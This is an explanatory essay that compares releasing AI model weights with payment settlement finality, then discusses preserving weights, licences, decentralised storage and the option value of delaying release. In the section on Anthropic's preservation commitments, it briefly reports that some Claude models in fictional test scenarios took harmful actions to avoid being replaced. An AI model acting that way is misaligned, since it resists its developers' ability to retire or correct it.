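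## Does settlement finality in finance help explain an AI release?

Settlement finality is a good analogy for the period before an AI release, when somebody can still stop it, but a poor one for what happens afterwards. Banks and regulators have spent decades deciding when it should become too late to cancel a payment, and who may cancel it until then. A developer about to publish a model's weights faces similar decisions. But the usual ways of correcting a mistaken payment don't work for weights, because a payment moves money between accounts, while a download creates another copy.

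### How a payment becomes final

Settlement is the step that discharges an obligation by transferring money or securities. Suppose a furniture maker owes a timber merchant €1 million and the two companies use different banks. The payment goes through roughly these steps.

1. The furniture maker tells its bank to pay.
2. The bank checks the account and sends a transfer order to a payment system, which connects banks that have accounts at the central bank.
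3. The system accepts the order. From a moment that the system's rules define, the bank can't take the order back.
4. The central bank subtracts €1 million from the paying bank's account and adds it to the receiving bank's. The payment between the banks has now settled.
5. The receiving bank adds €1 million to the merchant's account.

The merchant wants to know when the money is safe, because it may ship the timber or pay its own suppliers once it thinks it has been paid. CPSS-IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), a set of international standards from central bankers and securities regulators, describes final settlement as "a legally defined moment", when a transfer becomes irrevocable and unconditional. The law has to define that moment because a court could otherwise decide later that a payment didn't count, even if it had appeared in the merchant's balance.

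Under Principle 8 of these standards, a payment system should define when a bank can no longer revoke an order and when settlement becomes final. In the example, the first comes at step 3 and the second at step 4. Between them, the furniture maker's bank can't revoke the order, but it could still run out of money. Settlement should be final by the end of the day the payment is due, and preferably sooner.

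Settling payments sooner requires banks to have more money available. If bank A owes bank B €100 million and B owes A €90 million, then in a system that settles each payment separately and immediately, one bank must find the full amount it owes before the other pays. A system that settles in batches can have A pay only the €10 million difference, but until A pays, each bank runs the risk that the other will fail.

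### The failure of Herstatt Bank

Herstatt was only the 35th largest bank in West Germany when its supervisor withdrew its licence on June 26, 1974. According to Central Banking's *More than $1.4tn of daily FX trades face Herstatt risk*, the authorities closed it at 3:30 p.m. in Frankfurt, when it was still morning in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt German marks in Germany that day but never received the dollars it owed them in New York, as Norman (2015) explains in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*. American Banker's *‘Icon of Systemic Risk’ Haunts Industry Decades After Demise* (2011) puts the losses to banks around the world at about $620 million.

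Bankers now call this danger Herstatt risk. It arises when the two halves of an exchange become final at different times. The remedy is to link them so that neither half is final unless the other is too. CPMI-IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* (2012 standards, current online version) requires this of systems that settle such exchanges. Even so, only about a third of currency trades use this method to remove the risk fully, according to Central Banking.

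Norman found in the Bank of England's archives that New York banks responded to Herstatt's failure by holding back payments until the paying accounts had enough money in them. On two or three days, clearing went on until 1 a.m. On July 1, the New York Clearing House tried to get payments moving again by letting banks recall a payment on the morning after they had sent it. Banks rarely used this right. A Federal Reserve official counted only two or three recalls a day, all involving small banks.

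The right to recall payments still caused trouble, because nobody who received dollars could be sure until the next day that they would keep them. London's main banks refused to accept sterling payments that depended on a dollar payment going through in New York. Their chairman asked the New York banks to return to unconditional payments, and the Dutch bankers' association asked them to reconsider. Around the same time, the London bank Schroders reported that it needed half a day to raise deposits that had once taken five minutes. Schroders blamed Herstatt's failure in general, so it is unclear how much of the delay the recall rule caused. But the complaints show that a right to cancel can cause problems even when people rarely use it.

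### Protecting payments from bankruptcy

Bankruptcy law used to create a similar uncertainty. Some countries had a "zero-hour rule", under which a bankruptcy took effect from the midnight before the court's decision. If a court declared a bank insolvent at 3 p.m., the person winding it up could try to reclaim a payment it had made at 10 a.m., even if the recipient had already passed the money on.

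The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 98/26/EC on settlement finality in payment and securities settlement systems* (1998) removes this danger for the systems it covers. If the furniture maker's bank enters its order at 10 a.m. and insolvency proceedings open at 3 p.m., the order still binds everyone, including whoever takes over the failed bank. The proceedings can't retroactively change rights that arose earlier in the day. After the system's deadline for revoking an order, neither the bank nor any third party can revoke it.

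An order that enters the system after the proceedings open is protected only if the system carries it out within the same business day and the operator proves that, when the order became irrevocable, the operator neither knew of the proceedings nor should have known. The directive therefore protects people who relied on the system in good faith, but doesn't let a failed bank keep making payments to people it favours.

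The directive covers only systems that an EU country has formally designated, and countries disagree about when an order becomes irrevocable, which complicates cross-border payments. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on settlement finality* (2025) would replace the directive with a single set of rules that apply directly in every member state. It would also clarify how the law treats distributed ledgers, which are records that many computers keep jointly. The Council of the EU's *Savings and investments union* (2026) announced that EU governments had agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, but the regulation is not yet law.

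### Bitcoin and finality by degrees

Bitcoin has no operator to set rules for when a payment becomes final. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the payment record. Some of them, called miners, compete to solve a computing puzzle, and about every ten minutes a winner adds a new batch of payments, called a block. When two versions of the record conflict, the network accepts the longer chain of blocks.

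An attacker could exploit this by paying a merchant in bitcoin, collecting the goods, and secretly building a rival chain that leaves out the payment. If the rival chain became longer than the public one, the network would switch to it and the merchant would lose the money. Merchants protect themselves by waiting to hand over the goods until miners have added several blocks on top of the payment.

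If the attacker has a share q of the computing power and the honest miners have p = 1 − q, the chance of ever catching up from n blocks behind is

(q / p)ⁿ

An attacker with 10% of the computing power has a 1 in 9 chance of catching up from one block behind and about a 1 in 530,000 chance from six. The merchant's risk after waiting six blocks is much higher than 1 in 530,000, because the attacker has been building blocks in secret during the wait and is often fewer than six behind.

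Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, allowed for this and calculated a chance of about 0.02%. Grunspan and Pérez-Marco (2017), in *Double Spend Races*, found that the correct figure is about 0.06%. Nakamoto had assumed that the honest miners take exactly the average time to produce their blocks. In practice they are sometimes slow, which gives the attacker longer to work. The corrected formula is

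P(z) = 1 − Σ (pᶻqᵏ − qᶻpᵏ) · C(k + z − 1, k)

with the sum running from k = 0 to k = z − 1. Here z is the number of blocks the merchant waits for, k is the number the attacker may have built by then, and C counts the possible orders in which the two sides could have found their blocks. For a 10% attacker and a wait of two blocks, the terms are 0.8 and 0.144, which leaves a 5.6% chance of a successful attack.

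| Blocks the merchant waits for | Nakamoto's estimate for a 10% attacker | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

The chance that a Bitcoin payment will be reversed shrinks quickly as blocks are added but never reaches zero, and the wait grows steeply with the attacker's share of computing power. To get the risk below 0.1%, a merchant must wait for six blocks (about one hour at Bitcoin's usual pace) if the attacker has 10% of the computing power, 32 blocks (about five hours) at 30%, and 539 blocks (nearly four days) at 45%. An attacker with more than half always succeeds eventually, according to *Analysis of Hashrate-Based Double Spending* (2014).

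The same paper points out that the merchant's safety depends on the number of blocks, not the time spent waiting. In fact, Grunspan and Pérez-Marco calculated that the payment is less safe if six blocks take unusually long to arrive than if they come quickly.

Vasan (2024), in *Settling the Unsettled*, distinguishes this kind of finality from the legal kind. On Ethereum, another shared ledger, people call a transaction final once reversing it would cost an attacker more than the attacker could gain. Vasan argues that settlement is a legal matter, and that someone who loses money when a "final" transaction disappears currently has no recourse. A crypto investor published the paper, which also argues that the right safeguards could make public blockchains suitable for important transactions. But lawyers with no such aim make the same distinction in Legal 500's *From Pool To Payment* (2026),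 which warns that agreement among a network's computers does not by itself create legal finality.

Vasan also describes a modern form of Herstatt risk. If a trader swaps two digital currencies in one Ethereum transaction, a reversal undoes both halves and leaves the trader roughly where they started. If the trader paid for a currency by bank transfer, the reversal takes back the currency but doesn't refund the payment, because the bank transfer took place outside Ethereum.

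### Cancelling a day of nickel trades

Early on March 8, 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled in a few hours and passed $100,000 a tonne. Tsingshan, a Chinese producer, had bet heavily that the price would fall, and the rush to close such bets pushed it higher. The exchange suspended trading at 8:15 a.m. and later cancelled all nickel trades made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It feared that traders on the losing side would have to find nearly $20 billion in collateral and that several firms would default.

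The traders had agreed on prices, but nobody had yet delivered the metal and paid for it. The exchange could therefore cancel the contracts, as its rulebook allowed, without having to get anything back from anyone.

Two financial firms that lost profits from the cancellation, Elliott Associates and Jane Street, sued the exchange for more than $470 million. The High Court ruled for the exchange in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. The cancellation still did lasting damage to the exchange's reputation, because traders had assumed that agreed trades would stand. In 2025, the UK's financial regulator fined the exchange £9.2 million for its poor handling of the price surge.

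OpenAI's cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the nickel case in that OpenAI acted before the public had received anything, so it had nothing to retrieve.

### The DAO theft and the record that survived

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In June 2016, somebody exploited a flaw in the program and moved about 3.6 million ether (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $50 million, into a separate account. The fund's code stopped the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

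Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the software with an exception for this one case. The exception moved the ether to a refund program, where the fund's investors could reclaim their money. Most of the network switched to the new version on July 20. The change added a correction to the ledger and left other people's transactions as they were.

A minority refused to switch. They objected that Ethereum's supporters had promised a record nobody could tamper with, and that a theft didn't justify breaking that promise. They kept running the old software, so the old record continued as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether. Anyone who owned ether before the split now had coins on both records.

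Of these financial cases, the DAO comes closest to a release of weights, because a blockchain is a file that anyone can copy. The majority could write a new version but couldn't delete the old one from other people's computers. However, a currency is valuable largely because other people accept it, so the coins on the minority's record were worth only a fraction of those on the main one. A developer trying to recall a model would lack this advantage, because a copy of Larch, the hypothetical lock-opening model, would open locks just as well even if nobody else had one.

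### Where weights differ from money

The distinctions between legal and technical finality, and between revoking an order and reversing a settled payment, come from the settlement standards, the EU directive and the papers on Bitcoin and Ethereum. These sources don't cover the release of AI models. Applying the distinctions to model weights is an analogy, and it fails in several places.

Economists call money a rival good because one person's having it leaves less for others. After the furniture maker pays, its bank has €1 million less and the merchant's has €1 million more. This is why a mistaken payment can be corrected even after it is final. In August 2020, Citibank accidentally sent nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Some lenders kept about $500 million between them until an appeals court ruled for Citibank in 2022. The lenders could send the money back without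 anyone cancelling the original transfers.

Larch's developer has no equivalent remedy. It still has the weights, so a downloader who sent the file back would only give it a spare copy, and could keep one too. The developer needs downloaders to delete their copies, but it can't observe whether they do.

Payments also have an authoritative record. A bank's balance at the central bank is an entry in the central bank's ledger, so changing the entry changes how much money the bank has. The zero-hour rule was so dangerous because a court could undo a whole morning's payments by ordering banks to change their books. If a court declared the publication of Larch void, every copy would still work, and the court would have no list of holders to send the order to.

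A hosted model is much more like a bank account in this respect. Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 because access depended on records that it and its cloud hosts controlled. A developer that shares weights with a few known partners at least knows who received them.

Reversing a release of model weights also takes far more agreement than reversing a financial transaction. The London Metal Exchange could cancel the nickel trades by itself, and a majority of Ethereum's users could restore most of the DAO's money in a form that others would accept. A complete recall of weights needs every holder to cooperate.

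The greatest difference is whom finality protects. Payment finality protects the receiver and everyone the receiver has since paid. They have usually done nothing wrong, and a reversal could pass a failed bank's losses on to them, so regulators have good reason to want payments to become final quickly.

When a developer publishes weights, finality protects the people who download them. A hospital that has built a tool on an open-weight model benefits much as the timber merchant does, because nobody can take the model away after the hospital has come to rely on it. But the burglar who downloads Larch gets the same protection, which harms lock owners who had no part in the release. The case for fast finality in payments therefore doesn't support publishing weights quickly, and if the model may be dangerous, the interests of third parties are a reason against doing so.

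Fast, final payments create a similar problem in finance, because swindlers can move a victim's money on before anyone notices. Since October 2024, banks in the UK have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The original payment stands, but the loss shifts to companies that can afford it. Something similar might work for burglaries involving Larch, if the developer or an insurer paid for new locks. It would work much less well for a model that helped somebody cause deaths, because money compensates poorly for a death and the losses could exceed anything a developer could pay.

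### Would a secret or a living organism be a better comparison?

The release itself is more like publishing a secret than settling a financial transaction. The person who reveals a secret still knows it, nobody keeps a list of those who have heard it, and telling it back to that person does not make it secret again. Courts also have far more power before publication than after. In March 1979, a US judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper had printed similar information. An order against one magazine was pointless once readers could find the information elsewhere, just as erasing one model does little if a rival model has the same abilities.

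However, a secret is easier to use than a large model. Someone who learns a safe's combination needs no equipment to use it, whereas running a model as large as Kimi K3 requires expensive chips. Governments can therefore make a large model harder to use after its release, which they can't do with a secret. A model is also more adaptable than a safe's combination, because users can fine-tune it for purposes that its developer never considered.

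Releasing an AI model is like releasing an organism in that a few survivors can undo a removal. In 1935, Australian scientists imported about 100 cane toads to control beetles in sugar-cane fields. Common estimates now put the population at around 200 million. Killing 99% of them would leave two million to breed. A model could similarly spread across the internet again from a few public copies, and its derivatives would vary as members of a species do.

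The comparison with toads makes weights sound more active than they are, because a file normally spreads only when someone chooses to copy it. It may also make removal look easier than it is. Conservationists have eradicated rats from whole islands, including South Georgia in the Atlantic, which they declared free of rodents in 2018 after dropping poisoned bait across it from helicopters. This worked because the rats had to eat and new ones could not easily reach the island. A copy of a model on a disconnected drive needs no food, and its owner can bring it back online from anywhere. Such copies are more like seeds that lie dormant in the soil for years.

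All of these comparisons are imperfect. Comparing a release to a secret probably best explains why it is hard to reverse, and comparing it to an organism adds a useful warning about partial removal. Finance, unlike the other two, has detailed procedures for deciding when to go ahead.

### What developers could borrow from payment systems

A developer could start by defining the moment after which a release can't be undone, as a payment system has to do for transfers. For Kimi K3, that moment came when Moonshot AI let the public download the weights, not when it first offered the model on its own platform. A developer might upload the files privately to Hugging Face the day before, which is a little like submitting a transfer order. It could still withdraw the model then by deleting the files, but not after it had made the page public and strangers had downloaded copies.

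The law can make a payment final at whatever moment the payment system's rules specify. An AI developer can set only the latest moment at which its release becomes final, because the weights may leak earlier. Meta meant to limit LLaMA to approved researchers, but in practice the release became irreversible when somebody leaked it. A developer that gives the weights to partners early should therefore treat that step as possibly irreversible.

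The second idea worth borrowing is a cancellation window. The DAO's investors recovered their money largely because the code made the thief wait. Moonshot also had a window, because it hosted K3 for 11 days before publishing it, although nothing suggests that it planned to use that time to reconsider. A pause helps only if someone is looking for problems and has the power to stop the release. Developers can also widen access in stages, which gives them several chances to stop.

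The New York banks' experience suggests that a developer should say plainly that a release is provisional. The banks' recall rule caused trouble because they had to act on payments that they might lose the next morning. Customers can't build a product on weights they haven't yet received, so a cancelled publication should usually hurt them less than a recalled payment hurt a bank in 1974. But customers may already have bought chips or turned down other suppliers because they expected to get the model. The developer could reduce that harm by setting a firm date for its decision.

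Bitcoin merchants can wait for more confirmations when they have more to lose. A café might accept a payment at once, while someone selling a house would wait for many blocks. A developer could likewise ask for more evidence before publishing a more capable model. That evidence has to come from testing. A month in which nobody examines the model adds no evidence that it is safe, just as an hour without new blocks makes a payment no harder to reverse.

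The same principle can be applied to an AI release, but not with the same precision. The 0.06% figure assumes that the merchant knows the attacker's computing power and that the rules of the contest are fixed. Nobody has a comparable formula for how strangers might misuse a model over the next ten years. Even in Bitcoin's much simpler case, Nakamoto's estimate was less than half the correct figure.

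Finally, somebody needs the authority to cancel, and everyone involved should know who. Courts upheld the London Metal Exchange's cancellation because its rules already gave it that power. Ethereum had no agreed procedure for reversing a theft, and its community split. The US government and Anthropic had no agreed procedure for the Fable 5 jailbreak either. A developer could specify who may halt a publication, on what grounds, and at what hour that power ends.

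## What would it take to make a model deliberately permanent?

Publishing a model's weights makes the model very hard to destroy, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to use it in 30 years. To keep it usable, people have to store copies in several places and know which file is genuine. They also need working code, suitable chips, a legal right to run the model and enough money.

Some users and companies want this kind of permanence. Some ChatGPT users objected when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which they had come to rely on. Companies worry that a supplier will cut them off. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, an AI coding tool, from November. SpaceX had recently bought Cursor's parent company, and OpenAI could not be sure the new owner would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion*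 (2026). Open models reduce this dependence because an organisation can run them on its own infrastructure, according to the July industry letter defending them, as reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*.

Researchers need old models to repeat experiments and measure progress. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* describes this as a fairly uncontroversial reason to keep them. Some people also think models might have interests that deletion could harm.

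A company needs a model that responds immediately, but a researcher can usually wait a few days for someone to load an old one from an archive.

### What has to survive

| Condition | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Independent copies in several countries | One fire, bankruptcy or court order destroys every copy |
| A published hash | Somebody passes off an altered file as the original |
| Working code and suitable chips | The file survives, but nobody can run it |
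| A licence the owner can't revoke | The owner later forces archives and hosts to stop |
| Someone who pays | The file survives, but no service offers the model |

Keeping several copies isn't enough unless somebody replaces the ones that are lost. Suppose five archives each hold a copy, and each has a 5% chance of losing it in any given year. If nobody replaces lost copies, there is a 97% chance that all five will be gone after a century. If the archives replace lost copies every year, the model disappears only if all five fail in the same year. The chance of that within a century is about 1 in 32,000.

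This assumes that the archives fail for unrelated reasons. If all five are in one country, and its government has a 1% chance each year of ordering them to delete the model, the chance of losing it within a century rises to about 63%.

Most people currently get open weights from a single company, Hugging Face. It hosts more than three million models, and Nvidia has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every developer's models, but he resigned in November. The US Justice Department is investigating the deal, which may close in the first half of 2027 (Mint, 2026, *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*).

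Some bloggers have urged people to download their favourite models while they still can. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* also mentions that Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, with no evidence that Nvidia was involved. The site seems unlikely to close suddenly, but individual models can disappear even if it stays open.

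### Which file is the model?

A developer can publish a model's hash on release day, and anyone who later finds a copy can check that its hash matches. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code, so finding a different file with the same code by trial and error would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. An archive could also record a second kind of hash in case somebody finds a weakness in the first. The developer should publish the hashes in many places, because a forger who can replace both the file and its hash can avoid detection.

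A hash check is sometimes too strict. One of the bloggers recommended keeping 4-bit versions of models to save space, but these versions won't match the originals' hashes even if they give nearly the same answers.

*The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes a test, published by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues in 2025, that can recognise such relatives. The tester takes a sample of the original model's training examples and measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each one. If those probabilities correlate with the order in which the original was trained on the examples, the suspect probably descends from it. The test works even after fine-tuning. But the tester has to know the training order, which developers rarely publish, so a developer that wanted a permanent model would need to leave a record of that order with the archives.

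### Code and chips

One command on Moonshot AI's download page for Kimi K3 downloads the newest version of a program for running the model. That is convenient in 2026, but a future version might no longer support K3.

An archive should therefore keep the exact version of the program, the other software it depends on, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. It should also keep a plain description of the architecture, so a programmer could rewrite the code for chips that don't exist yet.

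Storing old chips is a poor long-term plan because they eventually fail, but newer machines can make an old model easier to run. In January 2026, Willison expected that Kimi K2.5, a 595-gigabyte model, could run on two $10,000 Apple desktop computers. K3 would need at least four machines with that much memory.

### Irrevocable licences and licences that end

Under the Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), each contributor grants users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute the work. A user who sues somebody for patent infringement over the work loses the patent licence, but no clause ends the copyright licence when a user breaks the conditions. Someone who passes on copies without the licence text may still be infringing copyright, but the licence does not require them to delete the model.

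Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), by contrast, lets the company terminate the agreement if a user breaches any of its terms, which include an acceptable use policy. The user must then "delete and cease use of" the model. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same termination clause.

Terminating a licence changes what the holder may legally do, but the model file still runs exactly as before. A well-known company that kept using Llama after termination would risk a lawsuit, while a hobbyist whom Meta can't identify would risk very little. Terminating one user's licence also shouldn't affect other users who have kept to the terms, so an archive that breached them would endanger only its own copy.

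K3's licence has no termination clause, but it doesn't contain the word "irrevocable" either. Lawyers disagree about whether an owner can withdraw a free licence that doesn't address the question, so Apache's explicit wording is safer for anyone planning decades ahead.

A licence can also lapse without any breach. Mistral AI's licence for its coding model Devstral 2, which Willison quotes, gives a company no rights if its worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. A growing business could therefore lose the right to use a model it depends on, then regain it if its monthly revenue fell below that limit.

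Even an irrevocable licence covers only rights that the developer owns. If other courts agree with the Munich court that weights can contain copies of song lyrics, a songwriter might be able to stop a host from offering an Apache-licensed model. The licence also doesn't oblige anyone to keep offering the model for download, as Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 showed.

### A preserved model may not be available

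A few terabytes of cloud storage cost a few hundred dollars a year. K3 needs at least 20 Nvidia H100 chips to run, and these usually come in servers of eight, so keeping it ready to answer means renting at least 24. At $3 per chip-hour, they would cost about $630,000 a year, or about $1,700 if the model were loaded for only one day.

At a 3% annual return after inflation, an endowment of about $10,000 would cover the $300 a year needed to store a model indefinitely, but keeping K3 running would take about $21 million. Users can cover the running cost while a model is popular. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on the day Moonshot published it, most charging $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These companies will have less reason to offer it once customers move to better models.

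A customer that uses an open-weight model through a host can also lose access suddenly. Databricks, a data and AI company, reserves the right in its terms for Kimi models to suspend a customer immediately. The customer could then move to another host or run the model itself, which it couldn't do with a closed model.

Anthropic has promised to preserve its closed models but has not promised to keep them available. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it said it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists.

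Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful actions to avoid it, and Anthropic hopes that a less final retirement will make this less likely. The fourth reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that retirement might matter morally for the models' own sake. Anthropic also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to record any preferences they express, though it didn't promise to act on those preferences.

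The cost of keeping models in service grows roughly in proportion to their number, so Anthropic doesn't keep every old model available. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3. Although Anthropic retired the model on January 5, 2026, paying users of its chat service can still talk to it, and others can apply to use it through the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise to keep other models available in this way.

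In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights for going further than any other AI lab had, but he also wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. *Model weight preservation* calls the commitment a good precedent but doubts that it directly helps the models. A stored file does nothing, so even if a running model has interests, it is unclear how keeping its weights on a disk would serve them.

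Haggstrom objects to the promise on safety grounds. Suppose a developer discovers after release that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Somebody could steal the weights as long as the developer has them, so Haggstrom thinks it might be reckless to keep them. In a later document about Claude's character and values, Anthropic allowed exceptions in "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. That partly meets the objection, but a developer might need to act before any court or government tells it to.

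In the same document, Anthropic said it would try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceased to exist. Whoever took them over would have to guard them as securely as Anthropic does.

### Checking that a developer has kept its promise

Outsiders can't currently tell whether a developer has deleted an old model. A 2026 proposal called "proof of retention" would let them check without seeing the weights. The developer would register a fingerprint of the file when it archived the model, then regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still held a matching file.

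Simply publishing the hash again wouldn't work, because the developer could delete the model and keep the hash. The test has to depend on the whole file and on a question that the developer can't predict. In a simple version, the developer divides the file into blocks and registers a fingerprint that covers all of them. Each month, a public lottery picks 460 blocks at random, and the developer has to show that it still has them. If it had lost 1% of the file, its chance of passing would be

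0.99⁴⁶⁰ ≈ 1%

Publishing the blocks themselves would slowly leak the model, so the proposal relies on existing cryptographic methods that produce a proof without revealing the contents.

A developer could still cheat by registering and keeping a file full of zeros. An outside auditor would have to confirm that the registered file was the real model by running it and comparing its answers with those of the public service, ideally while the developer was still serving the model. The auditor should also check that the developer has kept any decryption key, because a developer that had lost the key could still prove that it held the encrypted file, even though nobody could use it.

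These proofs would reveal a broken promise, but they couldn't restore a deleted model or give anyone access to a preserved one.

### Hosting without a central owner

Peer-to-peer networks don't rely on one developer or website. IPFS, one of the largest, uses a file's hash as its address, so a user who requests a particular model can check that the right file arrived. Anyone who downloads a file also offers it to others by default, which makes popular files harder to remove. But nobody has to keep a file, and once the last holder deletes it, the address stops working. Some users therefore pay "pinning" services to keep their files online.

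In practice, IPFS depends heavily on a few large companies. Balduf, Keizer and colleagues (2023), in *The Cloud Strikes Back*, mapped the network 101 times in about five weeks and found that almost 80% of its core servers ran in commercial data centres. Three cloud providers hosted 51.9% of these servers. An earlier study had put the cloud's share below 3%, but its method can count a home user again whenever their internet address changes.

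Balduf and colleagues also found that nearly 95% of the content was available from at least one cloud machine. Some of those files had copies elsewhere, so losing the cloud wouldn't necessarily erase them all. But *Studying the workload of a fully decentralized Web3 system* (2022) found that a small set of providers supplied most of the content. Many people reach IPFS through gateways, which are ordinary websites that fetch files from the network. Large companies such as Cloudflare dominated these gateways. A gateway that blocks a model hides it from casual users without deleting it. These measurements are several years old, and the shares may have changed.

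Other networks pay people to store files. Filecoin, the largest according to *The Finality Calculator* (2026), is a market in which storage providers must prove how much space they have committed. Storage deals have a fixed term, so somebody has to keep renewing them. Retrieval can also be slow. According to *Walrus* (2025), which presents a rival network, reading a file back from Filecoin's secured copy takes three hours for each unit of up to 32 gibibytes (about 34 gigabytes). K3 would fill 46 of these units, and a provider that unpacked them one at a time would need nearly six days.

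Arweave, another storage network, asks for a single payment that is meant to cover storage indefinitely. This can work if storage keeps getting cheaper. If it costs c in the first year and the cost falls by a fraction d each year, the total is

c + c(1 − d) + c(1 − d)² + … = c / d

If storage costs fall by 10% a year, a fund of ten times the first year's cost pays for storage forever. If they fall by 1% a year, the fund has to be 100 times that cost. If they stop falling, the fund eventually runs out unless it earns enough interest.

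The hardest records to remove are small ones that thousands of computers copy in full. A Bitcoin block holds at most about four megabytes, so storing K3 would fill every block for more than seven years. Its hash would take only 32 bytes. A blockchain is therefore a good place to record which file is the model, but somebody still has to store the model elsewhere and find the chips to run it.

### The same weights can behave differently

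*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, treats system prompts, operational controls and the application around a model as components separate from its weights. Changing any of them can change what the user sees, as OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt did. Anthropic planned to vary the prompts for a series of essays by Opus 3, giving the model very few instructions in some and access to the news in others.

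Somebody who wants an old chatbot back exactly as it was would therefore also need its system prompt, its tools and any memories it had stored about them. Some of this can't be frozen. A model that searches the web will give different answers as the web changes.

A host might save money by running a compressed version of K3 under the original name, and a customer who sees only the answers can't check the file's hash. Archives could keep a set of test prompts, along with the probabilities the original model gave to possible next tokens. If the host reveals its own probabilities, a customer could run the same prompts and compare the results.

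The same test would help a programmer who had rebuilt the software for new chips. Small differences would be normal, because chips round numbers in different ways. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A researcher repeating an old experiment should therefore compare many answers rather than expect one to match word for word.

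## Does irreversibility justify holding weights back?

Irreversibility justifies holding weights back while the developer is likely to learn something that would change its decision, but it doesn't by itself justify holding them back forever. The right length of delay depends on how much damage a hidden hazard could do, whether testing would find it and what other developers have already published.

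### What waiting is worth

A developer that waits can still publish the weights later. Economists call the benefit of keeping that choice "option value." In a 1974 paper on the irreversible development of natural areas, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this benefit matters even to people who don't mind taking risks.

Suppose the developer of Larch, the hypothetical lock-opening model, hasn't published it yet. Hosting Larch for three months first would cost 3 units of benefit, because people who need their own copy would have to wait. There is a 2% chance that those months reveal a serious hazard, in which case the developer keeps the weights. If publishing the hazard would cost L units, after subtracting any good the weights would do, waiting pays when

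0.02 × L > 3

so L has to be more than 150. If L is 400, waiting is worth 8 units and costs 3. If L is 100, waiting is worth only 2 units, and the developer should publish at once.

A developer can use the same calculation to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose the chance of finding the hazard is 1.2% in the first month, 0.5% in the second and 0.3% in the third, and each month of waiting loses one unit of value. With L at 400, the three months are worth 4.8, 2 and 1.2 units. If the chance falls to 0.2% in the fourth month, that month is worth only 0.8 units, less than the one unit lost by waiting, so the developer should publish after the third.

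The 2% combines two guesses, which could be a 4% chance that Larch has the hazard and a 50% chance that three months of hosted testing would find it. If testing would find it only one time in eight, the chance of discovery falls to 0.5%, and waiting is worthwhile only if L is above 600. A clean result would also be less reassuring, because it would leave about a 3.5% chance that Larch is hazardous, compared with about 2% under the better tests. Poor tests therefore make waiting less useful and publication more dangerous, so improving them may do more good than waiting longer.

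After good tests, the developer still has to decide whether to publish. With L at 400, a remaining 2% risk means an average loss of about 8 units. That is acceptable if publishing a safe Larch would bring 50 units of benefit, but not if it would bring only 5.

Now suppose a rival has published an equivalent model, and 90% of the damage would happen whatever Larch's developer did. Publishing a hazardous Larch would then add only 40 units of damage, so waiting is worth 0.8 units, which no longer justifies the 3 units lost to delay. But people who want a model of their own can use the rival's in the meantime, so less is lost to delay too. If the loss is only 0.3 units, waiting is worthwhile again. People who argue that a danger is "already out there" count the drop in added damage but leave out the drop in the loss from delay.

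### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) based its advice to President Biden on this idea. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from comparable closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already public. It concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

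NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another one. It added that most research is on models people can already use, so the evidence for restricting a model might emerge only after its release. One way to get that evidence earlier is to host the model for a period of testing before releasing its weights.

The 2024 conclusion is now mostly out of date. NTIA found then that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than the internet did. Open models are now much more capable, at least in computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are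 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

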